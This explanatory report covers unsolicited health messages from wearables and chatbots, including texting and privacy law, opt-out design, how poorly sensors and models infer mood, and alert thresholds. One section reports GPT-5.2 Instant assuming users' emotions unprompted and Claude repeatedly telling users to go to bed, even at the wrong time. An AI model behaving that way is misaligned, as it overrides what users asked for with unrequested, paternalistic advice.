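eCFR's *Delivery restrictions* exempts healthcare providers from the consent requirement if they meet certain conditions. The provider may contact only the mobile number the patient gave, must identify itself, and may send at most one message a day and three a week. A text should generally fit in 160 characters and must not cost the patient anything or count against their plan. Permitted purposes include appointment reminders, wellness check-ups, laboratory results, prescription notices and follow-up to prevent readmission,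 but not advertising or billing. Each text must explain that replying "STOP" ends the messages, and the provider must act on that reply immediately.

A hospital could therefore text a discharged heart patient on Monday, Wednesday and Friday to ask about swelling, but it could not add a line about its new sleep clinic. The exception covers hospitals, doctors' offices and other healthcare professionals, so it usually won't cover a company that sells a watch or a chatbot.

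The FCC has also changed what a request to stop covers. An earlier rule would have treated a refusal of one informational message as a refusal of every automated call and text from that sender, even on unrelated matters. The agency postponed that part to January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule* (2026), and then replaced it. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) describes the new version, which takes effect on 25 November 2026. It lets a sender treat the refusal of an informational message as covering only that category of message, so a patient can stop wellness tips and keep appointment reminders. If someone refuses a marketing message, the sender must stop all its marketing.

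The same order is less helpful to recipients in that it lets a sender name one exclusive way to opt out, such as a standard keyword or a website, if each message discloses it clearly. The sender may then ignore a reply such as "please leave me alone", which any human reader would understand. The FCC presents the change as a way to give consumers clear, simple and automated methods of opting out. A company whose product is a language model could not easily excuse itself by saying that its system failed to understand a plain request to stop.

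Some recipients may also find it harder to sue. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) reports a decision that the TCPA's private right to sue over do-not-call violations does not cover texts. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it does not make unwanted texts lawful elsewhere.

### Who protects the data

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to the contractors that handle data for them. Consumer health chatbots generally fall outside it, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in an analysis of Microsoft's Copilot Health. Many Americans nonetheless assume that medical privacy law covers all their medical information. OpenAI does not offer the contract that a hospital would need to use Health in ChatGPT under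 HIPAA, and it directs hospitals to separate products.

In the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), the center's Sara Geoghegan warns that medical records lose their HIPAA protection when shared with ChatGPT. This is true of OpenAI's copy, but the hospital's copy stays protected. Geoghegan adds that only the company's own promises bind it, and that it can change them at any time. This overstates the case, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule can apply to health apps. In 2023 the discount drug service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the commission accused it of sharing users' health information with advertising companies without telling the users.

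Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than a requested service needs, and separate consent before sharing it. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, so it is relevant to passive sensing. OpenAI acknowledges that this act and a similar one in Nevada may cover some of the information in its health features.

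The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, and a consumer app will usually need the one for explicit consent. The person must give that consent freely and for a specific purpose, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data revealing sensitive facts indirectly get the same protection. On this reading, step counts become health data once a system uses them to infer depression. OpenAI offers Health only in the United States. In Europe, a company that relied on a general plugin setting would struggle to show that users had explicitly consented to such inferences.

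### When refusing is costly

Consent means less when a person cannot easily refuse, as is often the case for children, employees and people with health insurance.

OpenAI first released Health to adults, but it now also describes a control that lets parents turn Health off for a linked teenager's account. The teenager can see the setting but not change it. Turning Health off deletes the synced data but leaves old chats in place. This control gives parents a veto but doesn't establish that the teenager wants the messages, so a sensible builder asks both the parent and the teenager. Under US law, online services need a parent's consent before they knowingly collect personal data from a child under 13. In the EU, the age at which a child can consent alone varies by country from 13 to 16.

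Research offers little guidance on how to ask young people for permission. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 just-in-time adaptive interventions for people aged 10 to 25. It could not compare how the studies dealt with ethical questions, as planned, because they reported too little. Substance use was the subject of 24 studies and mental health of 23, and a teenager may badly want to keep messages about either off a screen the family can see. Companies that handle permission poorly may also face more lawsuits. *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that a child-safety law signed on 10 September lets people sue chatbot operators for actual damages and legal fees.

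Employees may fear that refusing will look like a lack of commitment, or they may lose money by refusing. Federal rules let an employer's health plan reward people who meet certain health or activity goals with up to 30 percent of the cost of cover, which is $2,700 a year if cover costs $9,000. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires that medical questions in a workplace wellness programme be voluntary. In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), a federal court found that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had not justified its view that a programme with a 30 percent incentive was voluntary.

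European regulators are stricter. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, they considered it highly unlikely that employees could validly consent to an employer monitoring health data from their wearables. The practical answer is to send the messages to the employee and tell the employer nothing about that individual. Similarly, an insurer can pay the reward for something other than continuous monitoring, such as a yearly check-up, and let members turn off the prompts without losing the reward.

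### A checklist for the opt-out

1. Put the control in the message. One tap or a one-word reply should be enough, with no login, no request for a reason and no second screen that tries to change the person's mind.
2. Accept ordinary language. If a user tells a chatbot to stop sending them to bed, that sentence is the opt-out, and it should still apply in the next conversation.
3. Offer the topic first and everything second. Someone who is tired of sleep advice may still want walking prompts, and someone who wants neither should not have to refuse twice.
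4. Act at once on every channel. Changes to NHS App notifications can take up to 24 hours, which is long enough for several more messages. The system should check the person's current choice immediately before each send and cancel anything already waiting.
5. Keep emergency alerts on a separate switch. Turning off coaching should leave on a fall alarm or heart rhythm warning that the person chose, and the confirmation should list what remains. The person must be able to turn those off too, and the company must not label a walking prompt as an emergency. Whom to contact in a crisis needs a separate permission.
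6. Ask separately about the data. After stopping the messages, offer to stop collection and delete what the company holds, and state plainly what will remain in old conversations.
7. Charge nothing for refusal. The price, the other features and any insurance reward should stay the same, and a software update must not switch the messages back on.

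## Judging the user's emotional and physical state

Someone who has agreed to messages about stress can still object if one arrives while they are happily excited. Watches and phones record signals from the body or behaviour, not stress itself, and software infers from those signals how the person feels. To build such software, researchers usually collect sensor data from volunteers, ask them several times a day how they feel, and train a model to predict the answers. A company then applies the model to customers who have not answered those questions.

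The conversion can fail because one signal fits several states, because the volunteers' answers were unreliable, or because the customers differ from the volunteers.

### What each signal leaves open

| Signal | What the system records | Usual inference | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart | Pulse and the spacing of beats | Stress, fear | Exercise, caffeine, illness, excitement |
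| Sleep | Stillness and pulse at night | Fatigue, low mood | A new baby, a night shift, lying awake without moving |
| Movement | Steps, places visited, time at home | Low mood | Remote work, an injury, bad weather, a day off |
| Typing | Speed, pauses, corrections | Stress, fatigue | One free hand, a second language, a new phone |
| Text | The words a person writes | Almost any emotion | Jokes, quotations, habitual exaggeration |

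Stress scores are based mostly on heart measurements. When the body is on alert, the heart usually beats faster and the intervals between beats vary less, and the software treats this pattern as stress. Fear produces this pattern, but coffee, a fever or good news can too. A motion sensor can rule out exercise as the cause, but not these others.

Movement data is just as ambiguous. In *Graphing the Everyday*, Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026) point out that a sensor can register inactivity but not whether it is deliberate, restful or brief. A day at home may be a symptom of depression or a pleasant day off.

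### Stress scores against the wearer's own account

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, compared a commercial watch's stress score with the stress its wearers reported. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and received four short surveys a day, in which they rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes the watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100, based on heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. The researchers averaged the score over the half-hour around each survey and checked whether it was higher than the student's usual score when the student reported more stress than usual.

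The watch's stress scores were barely related to the stress students reported. Among 730 students, each extra point of reported stress went with an extra 0.49 points on the watch's 100-point scale. The standardized relationship was 0.026, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The rise never exceeded 0.67 points in any of 15 combinations of time window and timing, from 15 minutes to four hours. A substantial number of students had lower scores when they felt more stressed. Time of day mattered far more, as scores were about 19 to 23 points higher at the later surveys than in the morning. A message triggered by a high score would therefore depend more on the time of day than on how stressed the student felt.

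The watch did better on other states. Its "body battery", a score for the body's remaining energy, had a standardized link of −0.082 with reported tiredness, so students felt slightly more tired when the score was low. Recorded sleep duration had a link of 0.26 with how well students said they had slept, and each extra point of sleep quality went with about 20 more minutes of recorded sleep. Inferences are more reliable when they stay close to something the device can measure.

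Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations for the stress result. The watch may detect arousal, which is part of both excitement and worry. They cite a study in which the same model of watch showed raised stress readings after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Garmin also keeps its algorithm secret. About 57 percent of readings fell between 0 and 25, the range the company labels as rest. They speculate that this design may keep the watch from telling people too often that they are stressed.

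The students' answers have weaknesses too. A single question cannot cover everything people mean by stress, and the average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation for a watch to match. The study also excluded people with moderate or high levels of depression, and the link might be stronger among people under severe strain.

*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) suggests that the Garmin score does indicate mental stress, but that heart rate alone does so better. This is compatible with the student data, since stress may raise the score even if most high scores in daily life have another cause. Anyone designing a health message needs to know how often a high score means stress, and the student data suggest that it often does not.

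### Accuracy among new users

Published accuracy figures for this kind of inference vary widely. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, some phone-based studies have detected anxiety with more than 90 percent accuracy, but the median study has about 60 participants, and only 2 percent of studies test their model on an outside group. A model can do well on 60 similar people by learning habits that are predictive only in that group.

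In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly performance falls as the test becomes more realistic. They collected phone and Fitbit data from 282 students at a South Korean university, along with 53,139 reports of how the students felt, in three yearly rounds of about four weeks each. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high-stress moment a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stress one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

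| What the model had to predict | Best average AUROC for stress |
| --- | --- |
| Later moments for students whose earlier data it had | 0.627 |
| Students it had never seen, in the same year's round | about 0.55 |
| Students in another year's round | 0.525 |

Even in the best of these results, the model got more than a third of the pairs wrong. "High" stress here means only above the median report in the training data, so the models were not trained to single out severe cases. In the year for which the researchers had finer labels, anger was the easiest to predict from a student's own earlier data (0.673) and depressed mood the hardest (0.548). The yearly rounds differed in participants, devices and procedures, so the fall to 0.525 does not show how much a model's performance declines from the passage of a year alone. But a company that launches a feature will usually face all those changes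 at once.

Depression poses the same problem over longer periods. In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) used two weeks of location, screen use and sleep data from 650 American adults, a more varied group than most student samples, to predict whether they would report clinically significant symptoms. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, for people whose data was not used in training.

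The researchers then looked at which people the model misjudged. When they paired a healthy unemployed person with a depressed person from another employment group, the model correctly gave the unemployed person the lower risk only 38 percent of the time. When they paired a depressed employee with a healthy person who was not employed, it correctly gave the employee the higher risk 43 percent of the time. Both figures are worse than chance. A company using this model would tend to warn healthy people without jobs and miss depressed employees. This is probably because the same behaviour means different things in different groups. Younger people use their phones more than older people, for example, so a level of use that is unusual for a man of 70 may be ordinary for a woman of 20.

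Other tests have produced similar results. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, describe an earlier benchmark, GLOBEM, in which researchers tried 18 algorithms on four sets of phone and wearable data. When they trained the algorithms on one set and tested them on another, many of the results for depression were close to chance. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* reports that predictions from location data also did poorly when researchers moved to large, mixed samples.

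Training a separate model for each person avoids some of this. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) followed adults with recurrent depression for up to a year. Every evening, participants rated two core symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 20. The researchers trained each person's model on at least 60 days of data, tested it on a later period, and compared its predictions with a simple baseline, that person's average score so far.

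Simple linear models beat the average for 8 of the 11 people with enough data. More flexible models also beat it for 8, but not the same 8. The improvement ranged from about 0.05 points to just over 1 point on the 20-point scale. No single type of data was most useful for everyone.

The approach could help some patients, but it is a poor fit for a consumer product because it needs two months of daily ratings before it can begin, and 4 of the 15 volunteers did not supply enough of them. The comparison with a personal average is still worth copying. A company should not tell users that today is different unless its system judges their state more accurately than simply assuming they are about the same as usual.

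### Reading emotions from text

Text seems to be a more direct sign of emotion, because people can write what they feel. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked every emotion expressed in each post they had written, choosing from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Human readers and five LLMs then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored these labels with F1, which combines the share of the writer's emotions that were identified and the share of guesses that were right. A perfect score is 1.

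The LLMs scored 0.40. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, and readers from other groups scored 0.28. The models did better mainly because they named more emotions. On average across the emotions, only 38 percent of the models' guesses matched the author's own labels. The models were from 2024, and current ones may do better. The authors labelled posts that were up to a year old, so their labels may be imperfect.

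The poor human scores matter for newer models too, because many training sets for emotion recognition use labels from outside readers. A model that reproduces those labels perfectly has learned to predict which emotions readers see in a text, which may not be what the writer felt.

LLMs have done much better where people wrote or spoke at length about themselves. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* includes a study of 51 people interviewed about social anxiety. GPT-4's estimates from the transcripts correlated at 0.79 with the participants' questionnaire scores. In another study, a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training identified depression with 90 percent accuracy from two weeks of diary entries by 91 people. Both samples were small, and a chatbot that comments on someone's mood during a spreadsheet question has far less information than an interview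 or diary provides.

A model may read too much into so little evidence. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) identifies two main patterns in cases where LLMs overestimated the distress in a post. They focused on a striking phrase, or they inferred, without support from the post, that the writer was struggling to function. A sentence such as "this deadline is killing me" could easily lead to both mistakes.

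Personal details can mislead a model as well. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel (2026) tested six LLMs on messages from people in distress, adding or changing only a statement about the writer's identity. The models sometimes treated the identity as the cause of the distress without evidence, particularly when the writer belonged to a marginalized group. Many of these replies were otherwise empathetic. For instance, a gay man grieving for his father might get a warm message about the burden of prejudice. Kind wording makes the mistake harder to spot, and a reviewer who checks only the tone would approve the message.

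*Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports a more serious misreading by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The simulated user was a former teacher who was upset about her mother's illness and wanted to try burning sage and using lavender oil. The researchers wrote her as distressed but not delusional, but the model classified her as having a "spiritual-messianic" delusion and recommended that the chatbot gently challenge her thinking. The recommendation then went into the chatbot's instructions, so one wrong label could affect every later reply.

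### Judging the risk of suicide

Suicide risk is the highest-stakes inference, and trained people disagree about it. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated transcripts of conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Two clinicians assigned the same severity of suicide risk only 65.7 percent of the time, but they agreed in 98.2 percent of comparisons on whether the chatbot's clinical judgement was sound. Stating a precise risk level therefore goes beyond what experts can agree on, even when everyone agrees that the person needs attention.

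Vowels and colleagues then tested 125 configurations of 33 LLMs in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. The models were weaker at exploring the risk, which includes asking about the person's circumstances and what protects them. The average score for this was 79.9, and the worst configuration scored 22.1. Making the models reason for longer did not improve results on average.

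The conversations used artificial patients. The researchers found that these patients' language was similar to that of real users, but nobody in the real conversations was at risk. Real people in danger may disclose less, or do so differently.

Agreement with experts is also a limited standard. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM with four counsellors on 100 transcripts from a German crisis text line. The raters used a checklist of 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness and earlier attempts. The checklist records which factors are present, not how likely a person is to attempt suicide, so a model could match every counsellor and still not predict who will. Deciding what a system should do once it suspects danger is a separate problem.

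### Two chatbots that misjudged their users

OpenAI's announcement of 3 March 2026 acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It included the example of a user who asked why they could not find love in San Francisco. The reply began by assuring the user that they were not broken, and later said that none of its explanations meant they were unlovable. The user had asked one short question and mentioned neither fear. Someone in despair might have asked the same question, but so might someone who was curious or mildly fed up.

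OpenAI published the reply from the replacement model, GPT-5.3 Instant, next to the old one and praised it for going straight to the answer. The new reply is only a partial improvement. It drops the opening line, but its first sentence still includes a reassurance that there is usually nothing wrong with people in this position, and it ends by calling the problem "Not a personal failure." It also says the user tends to want authenticity and emotional connection. Nothing in the question supports that, although the model may have used earlier chats, since the reply also mentions that the user is about to move to New York.

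OpenAI has confirmed the behaviour and said the update responds to user feedback. It has not explained what caused the assumptions or how often they occurred. The announcement gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but not in misread emotions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the problem has shrunk.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 14 May 2026 that users had been complaining for months that Anthropic's Claude was telling them to go to bed. One user received the message "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Others said Claude often got the time wrong, for example by advising rest at 8:30 in the morning.

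Few facts are confirmed. Users posted many examples, and Anthropic's Sam McAllister acknowledged the "character tic" without giving a cause. RTTNews' *Anthropic Explains Claude's 'Go To Bed' Messages As Quirky AI Trait* (2026) calls his statement an explanation, although he only described the behavior.

The other explanations for the behaviour are guesses. Some users suspected a deliberate wellbeing feature, and others thought Anthropic was trying to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considered both unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it and Anthropic had just secured a large supply of computing power. McAllister's wish to fix the behaviour also counts against a deliberate feature. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, blamed phrases in the training text. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research company, suspected hidden instructions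 or the length of the conversation.

According to RTTNews, the advice tended to follow long chats. That fits Derikiants' idea about length, but it fits Liphardt's equally well, since people in books and online also say good night at the end of long conversations. Outsiders cannot tell from users' screenshots which explanation is right, but Anthropic could test both by varying a conversation's length and its apparent time of day independently.

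Whatever the cause, Claude lacked the facts the advice required. To judge whether someone should go to bed, an adviser needs to know at least the local time and when the person got up. A developer can give Claude access to a clock, but even with the correct time, Claude could not tell that a user works nights.

### What to do with a doubtful inference

Suppose a wristband detects that someone's pulse has been 20 beats per minute above its usual level for half an hour while they sat still. The system could respond in four ways.

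| Response | Example | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask first | "How are you feeling right now?" | Interrupts the person and needs an answer |
| Describe the data | "Your pulse has been about 20 beats above your usual level for half an hour." | Leaves the person to work out what it means |
| State the uncertainty | "This can happen with stress, caffeine or illness. Your wristband cannot tell which." | May worry someone who is well |
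| Stay silent | No message | Misses a person who wanted help |

Describing the data is the best default for a wearable. The wearer knows whether they have just had three coffees or an argument, so they can explain a reading that the sensor can't. A description can still be wrong. Siepe and colleagues note that Garmin watches may overestimate sleep compared with laboratory measurement, so it is safer to say "Your watch recorded seven hours of sleep" than "You slept seven hours", which can annoy someone who lay awake for two of them.

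Stating uncertainty works only if it changes what the reader believes. "You may be stressed" is true of almost everyone at almost any time, and the reader will probably remember "stressed" and forget "may". Naming the other possibilities is more honest. But if the model is hardly better than chance, the company should not send the message, however carefully it is worded.

A chatbot should not comment on a user's presumed feelings when the user has asked about something else. A person who wants dating advice loses nothing if the reply leaves those feelings out. The exception is when there are signs of danger, where Vowels and colleagues found too little questioning. How strong a sign should be before the chatbot speaks up depends on how many false alarms and missed cases the designer will accept.

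Asking users how they feel has the best evidence as a way to judge their state. Wang and colleagues used LLMs to predict from phone data whether each of 50 cancer survivors wanted help managing their emotions at a given moment. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing scores 0.5. The system scored 0.651 with phone data alone and 0.743 when it could also read a short diary entry the person had just written. Even an occasional question can be more informative than constant monitoring. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* found that, in a mostly healthy sample, phone data only modestly improved predictions based on people's initial symptom scores.

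### The cost of asking

One objection to asking users about their state is that the question is itself an unsolicited message. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues argue that systems that question people at the moment of need demand effort when people may have the least to spare. The people who most need help may also be the ones who do not reply. Wang and colleagues call this the "diary paradox". A system that depends on a diary entry lacks the information it needs when the person skips it, and studies of some groups have found that mood predicts whether a person will skip an entry.

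The objection is strong against a watch that buzzes several times a day to ask about feelings, but much weaker against a chatbot, whose user is already in the conversation and can answer in a few words or ignore the question. Designers can also reduce the burden by timing the question better.

*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) proposes a walking programme that asks people each morning how they are and lets them add something later. An algorithm first uses a few facts about the person's circumstances to decide whether to propose a prompt to walk. If it proposes one, an LLM reads the person's latest description of how they are and either lets the prompt through or cancels it. For example, it cancels the prompt if the person has written "I twisted my ankle".

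The LLM can cancel a message but cannot start one, so the worst result of misreading the description is a badly timed walking prompt or a missing one. It never tells the person how they feel. In simulations that included periods when people could not walk, the algorithm performed better with the LLM than without it. But another LLM wrote the simulated participants' descriptions, which were mostly as clear as the one about the ankle. Real people often just answer "fine", or fall ill a few hours after answering.

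Jayasiriwardene and colleagues tried asking even earlier. In a laboratory study, 16 people described their daily routine to a voice agent, which turned it into a schedule with free periods for later prompts. The software often misrepresented how people's days fitted together, though participants willingly corrected it when they could see the result. The schedule also didn't show whether they would have the energy or inclination to use a free half-hour.

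Among cancer survivors, phone data alone predicted whether people would say they were available for support with a balanced accuracy of 0.713, and adding the diary raised this only to 0.722. A system could therefore use phone sensors to choose a moment when a question is less likely to intrude, then rely on the person's answer to learn how they feel. This approach still needs a live trial. Wang and colleagues tested their system on 4,112 completed surveys, so everyone in the data was at least available enough to fill one in.

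## Setting the threshold for sending

Software that judges a person's state usually produces a score, such as an estimated risk of high blood pressure. Its designer has to choose how high the score must be before the system sends a message. Lowering this threshold means the system misses fewer people who need the message but disturbs more people who don't, and raising it does the reverse. Better data can reduce both kinds of error at once.

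Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. Someone looking at an alert wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of alerted people who have the condition. That value depends on both the algorithm and how common the condition is.

### Why most alerts about a rare condition are wrong

Suppose a million people wear a watch that checks for a heart condition, and 1 percent of them have it. The algorithm has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

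| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| No alert | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 alerts, 9,000 are correct, or about 15 percent, and 1,000 people with the condition get no alert. Most of the alerts are wrong because healthy people outnumber sick people 99 to 1, even though the algorithm wrongly flags only one healthy person in 20.

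The likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, gives the same answer faster. Here it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Before the alert, the odds of having the condition are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 makes them 18 to 99, a probability of 15 percent. The alert is usually wrong, but it is still informative because it makes the condition 15 times as likely.

For a rare condition, a designer gains much more by cutting false alarms than by catching the last few cases. Catching every case would raise the share of correct alerts only from 15 to 17 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent. The share also rises if the condition is more common. If 10 percent of users had it, 67 percent of the original algorithm's alerts would be correct. Predictive values from clinical studies can therefore be misleading. The review *Accuracy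 of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* notes that atrial fibrillation (AF), which raises the risk of stroke, is often more common in study samples than in the general population.

### How false alarms add up

A watch that checks its wearer once a week makes 52 checks a year. If each check has a 1 percent false alarm rate and the errors are independent, a healthy wearer has a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99^52).

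Errors are rarely independent, because whatever caused a false alarm one month may still be present the next. In the extreme case, the same 1 percent of healthy users get a false alarm every week and nobody else gets one. The total is the same as if the errors were independent, about one false alarm per year for every two healthy users. A company should therefore measure how many people get a false alarm in a year and how many each of them gets, since neither can be calculated from the error rate per check alone.

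Repeated readings can produce alerts for many people. In a Japanese study, *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 3,820 people aged 60 or over who were taking medication for hypertension and had no known atrial fibrillation (AF). The researchers asked participants to take two readings every morning and evening for three months, using blood pressure monitors that also recorded a 30-second ECG. The monitors displayed "possible AF" at least once to 1,700 of them. Cardiologists reviewed the flagged recordings and confirmed AF in 220 people, 13 percent of those alerted.

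That leaves 1,480 alerted people among the 3,600 without confirmed AF, also 41 percent. Someone who followed the instructions took about 360 readings. If errors are independent, one false alarm in roughly 680 readings would be enough to produce this result, so a monitor can classify almost every reading correctly and still send a false alarm to two in five people without AF.

### A rule for sending

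Let *p* be the probability that the person has the condition, *B* the benefit of a correct alert and *C* the cost of a false one, both compared with sending nothing. Sending an alert gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

For a walking prompt, *p* is the probability that the person could use one at that moment. The values below are invented, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*.

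| Message and circumstances | *B* | *C* | Send if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking prompt at a quiet moment | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Walking prompt during a meeting | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Walking prompt while the person may be driving | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Heart warning, if a false alarm costs a few minutes with a home ECG | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Heart warning, if a false alarm costs a clinic visit and weeks of worry | 100 | 25 | 20% |

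The quiet walking prompt and the more burdensome heart warning have the same threshold, although much more is at stake with the heart. High stakes alone do not justify a low threshold, because a false alarm about the heart is usually more burdensome too. The alert in the worked example, which has a 15 percent chance of being right, is worth sending if a false alarm leads only to a home recording, but not if it leads to a clinic visit and weeks of worry. It produces 5.5 false alarms for every correct one, so it breaks even when the benefit of a correct alert is 5.5 times the burden of a false alarm.

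That 15 percent is also an average. People whose scores barely pass the threshold are less likely to have the condition than people with very high scores, so an alert can be worthwhile on average but do more harm than good for people near the threshold. A designer should apply the rule to people who barely pass, using probabilities that match how often the condition occurs.

The rule leaves out several things that matter in practice. *B* applies only if the recipient acts, and in the Japanese study just 23.5 percent of alerted people visited a healthcare facility because of the alert within three months. The rule also treats each message separately, although a false alarm today may lead the person to ignore a correct one next month. Much of *C* can fall on doctors, whose time the watch company doesn't pay for. Finally, the rule uses a single value of *C*, even though a warning that barely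 bothers one person can keep another awake for a week.

### Heart and blood pressure alerts in use

The Apple Heart Study, an early large test of a watch alert, enrolled 419,297 people who reported no history of atrial fibrillation (AF). According to the review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, 2,161 of them (0.52 percent) received an irregular pulse notification over a median of 117 days. The researchers mailed ECG patches to people who had received a notification. Among the 450 who returned a patch with usable data, 34 percent had AF.

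When the researchers compared notifications with ECG recordings from the same moment, 84 percent of the notifications coincided with AF. Stanford Medicine's *Apple Heart Study demonstrates ability of wearable technology* (2019) attributes the gap between the two figures to AF coming and going, since participants wore the patch more than a week after the notification. The 34 percent therefore understates how often the watch was right. But nearly four-fifths of the people notified did not supply a usable patch, and the study could not count missed cases because people without a notification never got a patch. A later commentary, *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, lists the sensitivity of such watches in different populations as unknown.

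Researchers have measured how many cases of hypertension Apple's blood pressure alert misses. The algorithm scores 60-second pulse recordings, which the watch collects about every two hours while the wearer is awake and sitting still. It averages the scores over 30 days and compares the result with a threshold. Apple (2025) chose that threshold to keep false alarms low, accepting that the alert would miss many cases. In the validation study, 1,863 people with no diagnosis of hypertension supplied enough data from the watch and from a home blood pressure cuff, which they used twice a day for 30 days.

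| Average blood pressure at home | People | Received an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
| Elevated, but below hypertension | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135/85 or higher) | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

Overall sensitivity was 41.2 percent, which Apple describes as "nearly half", and specificity was 92.3 percent. The alert works better for severe cases, which matter most, though it still missed 130 of the 281 people in the group with the highest blood pressure. More than half of the false alarms went to people whose blood pressure was elevated. Apple argues, fairly, that they too may benefit from talking to a doctor and changing their habits, so the average false alarm does less harm than the word "false" suggests.

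The study covered one 30-day period. If errors were independent between periods, about 62 percent of people without hypertension would get at least one false alert over 12 periods. The true figure is probably much lower, because a healthy person's pulse that looks normal one month will usually look normal the next. Apple would have to follow the same people for a year to measure it.

The *JAMA* estimates by Cohen and colleagues apply these results to the American population. AAFP gives the likelihood ratios as 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert, and applying them to each group reproduces the published estimates. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) reports these figures:

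| Group without a diagnosis | Probability of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A Black adult who gets no alert is still almost twice as likely to have hypertension as the average person under 30 was before putting on the watch. The estimates by age are approximate because they use the same ratios for every age group, while Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60.

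Applied to the last column, the sending rule implies that everyone aged 60 or over should get a message, with or without an alert, if a correct message does more than about twice as much good as a false one does harm. A yearly reminder to use a blood pressure cuff would do this without any sensor, and it would match the guidelines that University of Utah Health cites, which recommend annual screening from the age of 40. The watch adds most for younger people, for whom the guidelines recommend screening only every three to five years if they have no other risk factors.

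Someone whose watch has several health-warning features can get a false alarm from any of them, so a company should add up the false alarms across all its features before it approves a threshold for a new one. Google, for example, brought blood pressure and insulin resistance trends to the Pixel Watch 3 and later models on 24 September (Mehta, 2026, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*).

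### Worry and extra tests

Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, asked participants in a Michigan study to report any irregular heartbeat alert from their Apple Watch or home blood pressure monitor. Of the 76 alerted people whom the team assessed, 5 turned out to have atrial fibrillation and 32 felt anxious about the alert, 26 of them mildly and 6 moderately. The average anxiety score was too low to suggest a disorder. Most of the alerts came from the blood pressure monitor, so the study is weak evidence about watches, but it suggests that alerts commonly cause brief, mild worry and less often cause serious distress.

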